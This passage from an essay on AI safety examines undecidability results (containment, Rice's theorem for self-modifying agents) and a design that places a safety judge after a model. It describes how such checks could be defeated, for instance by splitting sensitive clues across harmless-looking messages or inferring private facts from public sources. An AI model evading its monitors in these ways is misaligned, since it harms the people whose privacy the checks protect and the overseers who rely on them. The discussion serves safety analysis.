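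*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people. It describes a program that runs a second program and harms people if the second one ever stops. A procedure that could always tell whether this combination was harmful could also always tell whether the second program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete a hospital's files if it finds one. Knowing whether it will delete the files requires knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

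They conclude from this that nobody can contain a superintelligence, which they assume could run any program. But their definition of containment requires a guard to stop every harmful program *and* allow every harmless one. The proof doesn't rule out a cautious guard that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless. Such a guard would block some useful programs, perhaps many, but it wouldn't have to let a harmful one through.

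The busy beaver example also shows how much people can settle case by case. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of its size in a very simple language. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues, who use the example, reported that about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved, but an online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

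Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to agents that modify themselves. If a rule of self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one (and meets some technical conditions), no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule will leave that program's safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

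That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem excludes only a method that works for all programs, not a proof about the program somebody has actually built. Suppose that a program counts as safe if it answers every question with an even number. Each night, a rule adds 2 to all its answers, unless its answer to the first question is 0, in which case the rule adds 1. A program that answers 2 to everything will answer 4 the next day, then 6, then 8. It never stops changing, but it's easy to prove that it will always be safe. The theorem still applies to this rule, because the rule turns a safe program, the one that answers 0 to everything, into an unsafe one.

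The paper also proves that any checker that tests only a finite set of inputs, chosen by a known procedure, can approve a system that misbehaves on other inputs. The system in the proof misbehaves on every input outside the set, so a tester who chose even one new input at random would very probably catch it. Random tests are much less likely to catch a rare fault.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) prove the result closest to open-ended AI in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*. They call a system strongly open-ended if its complexity keeps growing and never falls back very far, using measures on which random noise counts as simple. A system is adapted at a given moment if a short program can reconstruct its environment from its state. They prove that if a strongly open-ended system keeps returning to adapted states, no algorithm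 can list the times when it is adapted. Even someone with a complete description of the system and its surroundings could predict only a limited number of these times.

This theorem is about adaptation and does not directly address safety. For example, it may be impossible to predict when simulated creatures will adapt to their valley, but easy to prove that they will never leave it. The definition is also much stricter than the one by Hughes and colleagues. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give only one example of a strongly open-ended system, and no computer could run it, because each step requires solving the halting problem.

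In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues argue from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI, and propose running many agents with different aims so that no one system dominates. In ten debates on ethical topics, open models changed their opinions more readily than proprietary ones. Diversity may be useful, but the experiments didn't test whether a mixed group prevents harm. Undecidability also doesn't imply that misalignment is inevitable, since some systems could be aligned even if no test works for all systems.

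### Building from parts already proved safe

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but point out that developers don't have to check arbitrary programs. They can start with a few parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. For example, someone who starts with 2 and 4 and uses only addition and multiplication can produce new even numbers forever without checking any of them. An agent that changed itself only in such ways could keep gaining abilities while the restriction held at every step.

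Their simplest design puts a judge, J, after a model, M. The judge looks at the input i and the model's output, and the system returns

M(i) if J(i, M(i)) = 1, and an approved default answer otherwise

Every answer then satisfies the judge, whatever the model is like inside. The design requires the model to finish its work, because the judge can only assess a completed output. A language model that stops after a fixed number of steps always finishes, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not. A judge that assesses each output separately may also miss what the outputs reveal together. For example, the insurance agent could report four clues about a customer in four messages, each harmless on its own, and leave the reader to combine them.

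Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee by making the whole agent stop after a limited number of steps, or by giving it a time penalty that grows until it exceeds any reward. Both methods are hard to reconcile with open-ended growth. Developers could start a new session from the stored results of the last one, but the chain of sessions would be another loop without a guaranteed end.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a proof about one finite system doesn't cover every finite system it might turn into, and that checking even one can be impractically slow. An exhaustive check of a model with 100-bit inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, tests. This is a good objection to checking systems that already exist, but it has less force against safe construction, where each permitted change comes with a proof that it preserves the property.

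The more serious limit is that somebody has to choose the right property to prove, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. The insurance company could prove that its agent will never open the records server, and the proof would remain valid even if the agent inferred the same facts from public posts. To prove that the agent protects privacy, which is what the company really wants, it would need a mathematical definition of privacy that covered methods nobody has invented yet.

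### From a list to a principle

The company could restrict its agent in several ways, which differ greatly in how easily people can check them.

| Restriction | How people can check it | How a new ability could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may do only the 500 tasks on a list | Look up each task | A listed task comes to include more than it did |
| The agent has no access to the records server | Inspect the software and its permissions | The agent infers the facts from other sources |
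| No message may contain text from a record | Compare each message with the records | The agent puts the facts in its own words |
| No message may raise the probability of an illness by more than 1 percentage point | Calculate it from a statistical model | The agent uses a clue that the model lacks |
| The agent must respect people's privacy | Ask a person or a language model | The judge doesn't recognise what the agent is doing |

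The list is as easy to check as the goals in Gaven and colleagues' small world. Only the principle at the bottom could cover a method nobody has thought of, but sensible judges may disagree about it, and no proof can settle who is right.

Some restrictions are easy to check and keep their meaning however clever the agent becomes. The restriction to theorems of arithmetic is one, and a rule that an agent may not approve changes to its own restrictions comes close. Rules like these concern formal objects or particular powers. It is harder to write such rules about privacy, harm and consent, because these depend on what other people know, want and can do, all of which the agent's own discoveries may change.

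The company could still use the principle to find out when a simpler rule has stopped working. It could recruit volunteers who agree to share their medical records with its testers, and ask each new version of the agent to guess the volunteers' illnesses from public information alone. If one version identifies 5 of 100 sick volunteers and the next identifies 80 without raising more false alarms, the ban on opening records now gives patients little privacy, and the company needs a new rule before it releases that version.
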